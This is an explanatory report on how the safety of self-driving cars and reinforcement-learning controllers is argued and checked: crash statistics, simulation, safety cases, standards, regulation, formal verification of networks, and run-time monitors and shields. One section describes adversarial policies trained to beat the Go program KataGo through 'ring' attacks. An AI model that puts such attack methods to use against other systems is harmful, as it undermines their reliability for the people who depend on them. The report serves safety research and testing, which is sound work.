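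Most of the software carries over from one release to the next, so treating every release as a completely new driver is too strict. Waymo says it combines the miles from all releases because smaller samples are less informative, and notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking similarly group several manufacturers' systems. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's development process has produced safe cars on average, but much weaker evidence about the safety of the next update. Waymo partly agrees, since it uses a separate safety process to decide whether a release is ready and checks that process afterwards against the crash record.

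Waymo also argues that people would die if we waited for perfect cars, and cites RAND modelling to support this. This is a serious argument for running the service, but a weaker one for tolerating the school-bus violations, because the Austin school district had asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school.

### Simulated miles

A simulator can generate as many encounters with school buses as its users want. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* reports that the company has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. If simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones, 10 billion miles without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate.

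Simulated miles are not as good as real ones, because the simulator determines what can go wrong. In open-loop simulation, the simplest kind, the car drives through a recording of real traffic. If it brakes harder than the original car did, the vehicle behind continues along its recorded path and may drive straight through it. Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation, in which a model determines how other road users react. If the simulated drivers brake more promptly than real ones, the simulator will miss some rear-end collisions. This matters because rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

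Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid typical human errors. But crashes by human drivers include no examples of errors that only a machine would make, such as driving off with a pedestrian underneath.

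Ellis and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary test sets. A model's test accuracy can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data the developers already have. Waymo writes that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, partly because simulation may smooth over unfamiliar situations.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers start with that claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, an analysis or a record. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with different shapes for claims, their context, the reasoning that connects them and the parts that still lack support.

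For the school-bus rule, a small part of such an argument might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises active bus signals | Tests at night, in rain and in low sun | In Austin, the car asked a remote agent |
| Remote agents answer correctly | Error rates from regular checks | The agent wrongly answered "No" |
| Waiting for the bus outranks clearing the way | Tests with many different predictions | A new release exposed the wrong order |
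| Every release preserves these properties | The same tests, repeated before release | Waymo's tests missed the fault |

Unlike average crash rates, the table shows the dependence on remote agents. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. This is evidence for the second claim, but an audit of procedures can't show how often the agents are wrong.

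*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sketched an early safety case for RL systems that continue to learn during use. It argued that such a system must always be in one of four conditions: operating safely, changing its behaviour safely, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. It left the evidence for all four to later work. The Cruise accident shows how difficult the last two can be, since the car dragged the pedestrian while moving toward a safer place to stop.

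Bragg and Habli also distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from leading indicators, which warn that a system is approaching an unsafe state. Crash rates are lagging indicators, but the rise in school-bus violations that Waymo's engineers noticed in October 2025 was a leading one, because no child had been hurt.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Three newer standards cover more of what went wrong in the cases described so far.

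- **UL 4600**, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people who support it. It provides long lists of hazards to consider and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular technology.
- **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for a situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Developers look for conditions that trigger such weaknesses, reduce the known dangerous scenarios and argue that few unknown ones remain.
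- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It asks developers for safety requirements for the component, suitable data, testing, monitoring after release and an argument that connects them.

The Uber and Cruise crashes fall mainly under ISO 21448. The standard would have required Uber to consider pedestrians outside crosswalks, a hazard the company already knew about. Cruise would have been less certain to find the unusual sequence of events in its crash by following the standard, because someone would have had to think of that sequence first. A developer can therefore comply with all three standards and still miss a fault.

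### A safety argument for an RL vehicle

These standards don't spell out how to argue for a component trained by RL. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, offer a procedure called AMLAS-RL. It adapts an earlier method, AMLAS, which engineers at the University of York had designed for supervised learning. Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending as little time as possible in eight unsafe zones. The procedure has six stages:

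1. **Scoping.** The engineers describe the vehicle and its surroundings and set the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60%, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of runs.
2. **Requirements for the RL component.** They translate the vehicle's requirements into requirements for the policy. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the two sets are identical.
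3. **Data management.** RL has no fixed training set, so the engineers assess the simulator instead, asking whether it is accurate and covers the conditions of use. They write plans for training and internal testing, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose a reward, train the policy and test it. In the example, the vehicle gains points for moving closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision.
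5. **Verification.** The separate team tests the policy against the requirements, without relying on its reward.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the complete system and keep a log of erroneous behaviour, including the sequence of actions that led to each failure.

The verification team ran 500 tests with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It used 5,000 further runs to estimate a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. Software then calculated the probabilities from that model.

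| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones (average) | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements from random starts but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to stage 3 and revising the plans. The developers' own test had not revealed the weakness, because random placement rarely puts the vehicle so close to the obstacle. Finding it is the procedure's best result, and it depended on the separate team's decision to test starts near the obstacle.

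The favourable figures are weaker evidence than they look. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 57%. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 runs to show that it exceeds 60%. That many runs are feasible in a simulator, but the team did far fewer.

The requirement limits how long the vehicle can spend in unsafe zones during each run, but the test figure is an average across runs. If the vehicle spent no time in unsafe zones in three quarters of its runs and 62 steps there in the others, the average would be 15.5 steps, but a quarter of the runs would break the requirement. A reviewer should reject this evidence even for the random starts.

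The published formulas also contain errors. One is meant to require the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of runs, but two labels are swapped, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of runs. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The results suggest that the team used the intended versions. Still, a safety case needs reviewers who check that each formula expresses the intended requirement.

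Imrie and colleagues did not reach stage 6 with this vehicle, and they plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. Their example shows how to organise an argument and find gaps in it, but not yet that the procedure can produce a convincing safety case for a vehicle on public roads.

### Recalls or approval in advance

The United States relies mainly on evidence gathered after deployment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can then investigate and seek a recall. These standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, so a robotaxi does not have to pass a federal driving test before it uses public roads. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

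The investigation of Tesla's Cybercab illustrates the limits of self-certification. Tesla began offering rides in these two-seat taxis in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether they comply with federal rules, because they have no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), an Associated Press story. The inquiry is about required equipment, so even a finding in Tesla's favour would not establish whether the car's software stops for school buses.

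A system based on recalls also needs good data about vehicles in use. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Of the robotaxi companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo provided its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the others. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

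Koopman proposes that federal standards include driving tests for high-risk rules, such as stopping for school buses and red lights. Koopman also suggests that states give automated drivers penalty points, as they do with human drivers, and suspend or restrict a service after repeated violations. The tests would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road, though Koopman accepts that passing them would not prove a car safe.

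Britain, the European Union and the UN's vehicle regulations require self-driving vehicles to be approved before use. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. That standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in Waymo's comparison, but harder to measure, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers as a group.

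EU rules from 2022 require a manufacturer of fully automated vehicles to submit a safety analysis, have its safety management audited, pass tests and report on safety after approval. UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, and UN experts have drafted broader rules that combine a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in use. Countries that apply such a UN regulation accept each other's approvals, but the United States does not take part.

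Advance approval might not have prevented Waymo's school-bus violations. The fault came in an update to a service that had been carrying passengers for years, so the authority would have had to review the update and find a problem that Waymo had missed in its own tests. UN rules on software updates require manufacturers to assess whether a change affects an approved system and, if it does, to return to the authority. For the August 2025 release, someone at Waymo would have had to recognise that a change in how the software predicted other drivers' intentions could affect what the car does behind a school bus.

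## What can be proved about a trained network?

Software can now prove that a trained neural network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a precisely defined set. This works for small controllers with a few numerical inputs. For networks that process images, the set usually contains only slightly altered versions of one picture. A proof that a car never passes a stopped school bus would also have to cover the car's motion, other people's behaviour and every image in which such a bus can appear.

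### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The clearest example of a system that performs well on average but almost always fails in some situations comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, learned by RL from games against itself and plays far better than any human.

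Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

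Researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

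The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. A Go expert on the team learned its method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. The old adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later versions and against two other defences:

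| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
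| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 steps. But none of the defended programs withstood new attackers, and most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring that a human could easily counter.

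The later paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining two designs defends better against the ring adversary. That is encouraging, but KataGo also resisted the old adversary until researchers trained that adversary further. A convincing test would use an attacker trained against the new network.

These win rates show that excellent average performance doesn't limit how bad the worst case can be, and that training on a known failure can leave close variants of it unfixed. They don't indicate how often a car will fail, because pedestrians don't spend months searching for a robotaxi's weaknesses.

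### A proof by hand

Neural-network verification starts with a network N, a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs. The task is to prove that N(x) is not forbidden for any x in X, or to find an x for which it is. Searching for such an x without attempting a proof is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that falsification is a good way to find bugs, but an unsuccessful search provides no guarantee.

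Take a network with one input and two internal units. The input x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right, and it lies between −1 and 1. The output y is how much the car should slow down, in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

These units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are called ReLUs and are very common. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values between them untested. Interval bounds cover all the values at once by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2.

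This doesn't prove the specification, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is correct but loose. It allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which can't happen, since h₁ is 1 only at the right edge of the range and h₂ only at the left edge. The calculation doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers that fact. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

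The work of splitting grows quickly with the number of units. Each unit is either off (zero) or on, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting only units that are on for some inputs in the set and off for others, and by stopping work on a branch as soon as its bounds prove the specification.

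Better bounds also reduce the need to split. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The most successful verifiers combine such linear bounds with splitting and run many cases in parallel on graphics chips.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The five inputs describe the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

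Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Verifiers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Later tools settled the open cases, with mixed results:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. This holds for all 45 networks.
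- In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice. Most of the networks violate this property.
- If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict". This holds for 42 networks and fails for three.

None of these violations would necessarily cause a collision. A network that rates "clear of conflict" worst when the other aircraft is far away would cause an unnecessary turn. The three networks that fail the last property handle aircraft that will stay at safely different heights the longest, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice there and the property may be too strict. A counterexample shows that the network does not meet the specification, but an engineer still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

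Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to reproduce a large table of advice, without using RL. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory with a network that learned by RL to avoid other aircraft. The team made the proof feasible by reducing the range of inputs to check. Verification works the same way however a network was trained, because it examines only the finished network.

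### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports a time limit of 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and reporting counterexamples to 1,182.

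That 94% success rate depends on the choice of checks, which the competing teams made by vote. A deliberately simple tool, which searched for counterexamples and then tried two standard ways of calculating bounds, settled 46%. The networks also varied enormously in size, and the input sets for the larger ones were often narrow:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by one check |
|---|---|---|
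| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved by, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of what a proof achieves, because a proof about a small controller may cover every state the controller can encounter, and a proof about a huge network may cover almost nothing that happens on a road.

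Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs. For 66.0% of them, a verifier could prove that the label would stay correct even if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255, less than 1% of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier produced proofs for 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per photograph, the verifier left about 5% of 60,000 such checks on six networks undecided.

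Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Some checks, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. Without these, a false proof might go unnoticed if no other tool found the violation. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce, along with its verdict, a proof that a separate program could check.

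The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 checks and does not appear in the list of tools with incorrect answers. That record is impressive, but a separately checked proof would be better evidence, whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

### From one decision to a whole drive

A proof about a single decision isn't enough for a car, because each decision changes the situation in which the car makes the next one. If f describes how the world responds, the states evolve as

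sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible initial states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a forbidden state, the system is safe for that number of steps. Engineers call this a closed-loop check because the controller's output feeds back into its input.

The trouble is that loose bounds accumulate. Suppose the two units from the earlier example also steer the car. The steering output is u = h₁ − h₂, which always equals x, and each step moves the car by half of u towards the centre of the lane:

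xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − u/2

The car's distance from the centre halves with every step, so a car that starts 1 metre away is about 1 millimetre away after ten steps. But interval bounds are computed as if x and u were unrelated numbers between −1 and 1, which gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it reaches 58 metres from the centre. A better tool tracks the relation between u and x, but for a large network it can do so only approximately, and some error remains at each step.

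Another approach avoids stepping through time. Engineers look for a set of safe states that the system can never leave. If every permitted action in the set leads to another state in the set, a proof about one step covers a drive of any length. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a car approaching a stop sign. The car may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if

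2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Here d is the distance to the sign, v is the speed, b is the braking rate, A is the greatest acceleration and ε is the longest time between decisions. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2, and makes a new decision every tenth of a second. It may accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away. If it does, it covers 1.01 metres before its next decision and reaches 10.2 metres per second. It then needs 10.4 metres to stop, for a total of 11.4 metres, so it can still stop in time. The same argument applies at every later decision, which proves that a car that can stop in time at the start never passes the sign.

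The rule in this example is hand-written, and a learned policy could choose freely among the actions it permits. Proving such a result about a learned controller itself is harder. The 2026 competition included checks of this kind, in which one network combines the controller, the equations of motion and a learned description of the safe set. The systems had between two and six state variables, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters. One set of 80 checks involved a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. Its equations of motion were a small network trained to approximate the drone, so a proof would apply to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

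If the agent's surroundings involve chance, the result is a probability. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to cross a grid of 36 squares while a second learning agent tried to collide with it. After 2,000 training runs, the researchers used 100 more to build a model of the agent's movements. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the agent would reach its goal within 100 steps. The calculation is exact for the model, but the model describes the agent's encounters with only one opponent. A newly trained opponent could make the probability wrong, just as newly trained opponents repeatedly beat the defended Go programs.

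### What the proofs leave out

Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most proofs about vehicles: the system knows where the relevant objects are, the designers have a complete description of what everyone might do, and the equations of motion are accurate enough.

The assumption about objects is the hardest to justify for a car with cameras. The stop-sign proof takes the distance d as given, but a real car has to estimate it from an image. Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a precise description of all images that contain one. Detectors are trained from examples because nobody can write such a description.

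Verifiers therefore check small changes to particular images. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers the competition's camera movement of 0.01 millimetres in a millionth of a second. Such a proof rules out certain sudden errors around one view, but it doesn't cover the view a moment later or on a different street.

Some researchers use a second network to define the set of images. In one competition task, a generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. It produces the camera view, which a controller uses to steer. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as a single network with four inputs, and can check whole ranges of positions. This is an advance on changing pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway at sunset if the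 generator can't produce one.

The other two assumptions can fail even if perception is perfect. On a wet road, the car in the stop-sign example might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It would need 16.7 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, which is more than the 11.4 metres in the proof. A model of traffic must include every action that other people might take, and a designer could easily leave out a sequence of events like the one in the Cruise accident.

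Rounding can also invalidate a proof. In exact arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. A chip using a common 32-bit number format gets 1 if it subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because it can't store 100,000,001 exactly. Two chips may add up a network's terms in different orders, so an output just within the limit on one may be just outside it on the other.

Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules for this reason. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output misses the forbidden range by up to 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. Rounding is a much easier problem than the missing definition of a pedestrian, because engineers can protect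 a proof by requiring a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding.

### Combining proofs with statistics

Bensalem and colleagues accept that formal methods can't handle the largest networks. They propose that engineers first analyse and simulate the whole system to find out how its parts interact, then examine each learned component in detail to establish how often it fails. Engineers attempt a formal proof about a component only after searches for errors have found none. If a proof isn't feasible, they estimate reliability from data recorded in use.

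The stop-sign example shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose the car's estimate of its distance to the sign is never wrong by more than half a metre. If the car accelerates only when the estimate is at least 11.9 metres, the true distance is at least 11.4 metres and the proof still holds. The engineers then need to know how often the error exceeds half a metre, counting signs the car fails to detect. If this never happens in 30,000 independent encounters with stop signs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. If the brakes work as modelled, the same bound applies to how often the car passes a sign.

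This division of labour partly answers Fulton and colleagues' objection to purely statistical evidence, that even a slight modification requires a complete new certification. If a developer such as Waymo replaced its perception software, it would have to repeat the 30,000 encounters, but the proof about braking would remain valid. Repeating the encounters is far less work than driving hundreds of millions of miles again to measure the death rate.

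Two of the competition's tools, both from Vanderbilt University, also offer statistical bounds for networks too large for a full proof. They use conformal prediction, which runs the network on sample inputs and calculates a range that will contain the output for a new input with a stated probability, such as 99%.

However, a statistical bound holds only if the new input comes from the same source as the samples. The rings that KataGo misjudged would have been very rare in a sample of ordinary games, so a bound based on those games could have been correct but useless against the adversary. On the road, a change in conditions, such as a new kind of roadworks, poses the same danger by making a once-rare situation common. A proof that covers the situation remains valid however common it becomes.

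## Can a run-time monitor supply the missing guarantee?

A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks a system while it operates and can override it. Engineers can prove that a simple monitor keeps a vehicle from breaking a rule without proving anything about the learned policy it supervises. The proof assumes that the monitor perceives the situation correctly, its model of the world is accurate, a safe action is always available, and the rule is the right one. Each of these assumptions can fail for a car behind a school bus.

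### Simple components that overrule complex ones

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The software was supervising a human, but the same design works for a learned controller, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller makes its decisions.

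In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

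Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists because their consequences lie in the future. Simplex, which Sha and others developed for controllers, therefore combines an unproved advanced controller, a proved baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the baseline controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the system leaves those states. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

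The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal controller runs complex software, while its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

In traditional Simplex, the baseline controller stays in charge after a switch. In a robotaxi, one false alarm would then end normal driving for the rest of the trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that can return control to a neural network and retrain it after a potentially unsafe command.

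The proof about the monitor still holds when engineers replace the advanced controller, which matters for a fleet that receives frequent software updates. The decision module also provides a rule for choosing between conflicting commands, which Uber's test car lacked in Tempe.

### Computing a shield for the school bus

A shield is a run-time monitor that software builds from a formal specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for RL agents. Designers supply a safety rule in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a rough model of the agent's surroundings. A program combines the two into a game. At every step the surroundings move first and the agent responds, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the surroundings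 do, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of that region. Zheng and colleagues' October 2026 research agenda still puts shielding and Simplex switching at the centre of run-time assurance.

In a toy version of the school-bus problem, a car approaches the rear of a stopped bus along a row of cells. At each step, the bus driver sets the red lights on or off. The car then changes its speed by at most 1, up to a maximum of 3 cells per step, and moves forward at its new speed. The car must not move past the rear of the bus while the lights are on. For simplicity, a car that crosses the rear of the bus counts as past the bus.

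With between zero and six free cells ahead of the car and four possible speeds, there are 28 states. The program removes the hopeless ones in rounds:

- **Round 1** removes the states in which the car would have to pass at once if the lights came on. These are speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with no free cells or one.
- **Round 2** removes speed 3 with two free cells. The car could slow to 2 without passing, but it would then have no free cells left, a state that round 1 removed.
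- **Round 3** removes nothing, so the remaining 24 states are the winning region.

The shield is then a table of permitted speeds. The car picks one of them that is within 1 of its present speed.

| Free cells ahead | Permitted speeds, lights on | Permitted speeds, lights off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

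With three to five free cells, the shield blocks speed 3 even when the lights are off, because if they came on at the next step, the car could no longer stop. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

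The row for two free cells looks odd because, with the lights off, the shield blocks speed 2 but permits speed 3. At speed 2 the car would end the step directly behind the bus, moving too fast to stop if the lights came on, whereas at speed 3 it would already be past. The shield therefore permits the car to race past the bus before its driver can switch on the lights, because the rule doesn't forbid it.

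Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than the abstraction makes necessary. Both results hold only while the world behaves as the abstraction describes. Once it deviates, the game counts as won, so the shield no longer guarantees anything.

### How shields performed in tests

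Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents followed their safety rules, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. Shielding usually sped up learning, though it made no difference to the score in Seaquest. The grid, car and tank shields each took about two seconds or less to compute.

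The tests favoured shields because perception could not fail. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the simulator gave the shield the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly. The car's shield only needed to know which walls were near, and it got that from the car's exact position.

An agent can also come to depend on its shield. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the ordinary reward, training does not discourage the agent from choosing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training.

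Large environments are a further obstacle. The water-tank game had 602 states, far fewer than any city street would need. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues write in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that shields for large environments take a long time to compute and require huge tables. They describe an alternative that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs. Its computing time has no upper limit, so it suits agents that can safely wait for an answer, which a moving car often cannot do.

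### Checking whether the world still fits the model

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add a check on the model. Their method, justified speculative control, starts from a computer-checked proof about a set of permitted actions and the equations of motion. Software derives two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor admits only actions that the proof covers, and the model monitor checks whether the result of the last action fits the equations. As long as the result fits, the agent must choose an action that the controller monitor admits. If it doesn't fit, the agent may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to trust the permitted ones.

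Fulton and Platzer tried run-time monitoring on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. They tested the trained agents from 12,848 starting states, excluding states where no action could prevent a crash. After 100,000 training steps, an ordinary RL agent crashed from 10,492 of these states, while the monitored agent did not crash from any.

But from 12,375 starting states, the monitored agent fell so far behind that it lost the car ahead. It followed properly from only 473, or 3.7%, though the ordinary agent did even worse, with only 72. The paper's text says monitoring reduced the number of cases in which the agent lost the car, but its table contradicts this. Dropping back never violates the safety rule, so a proof that the agent obeys the rule doesn't rule out dropping back.

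In a second experiment, random disturbances shifted the cars' relative position in ways the model did not allow, so the proof no longer applied. Monitored agents then crashed from between three and seven starting states, depending on how long they had trained, which was far fewer than for the ordinary agents. Small departures from the model therefore had a limited effect on safety in this test.

A model monitor can detect a departure from the model only after it happens. In the earlier stop-sign example, the monitor would not detect that a wet road had weakened the brakes until the car braked, and by then the car might be too close to the sign to stop. Engineers can avoid this by assuming weak brakes from the start, but the car will then drive more slowly on dry roads too.

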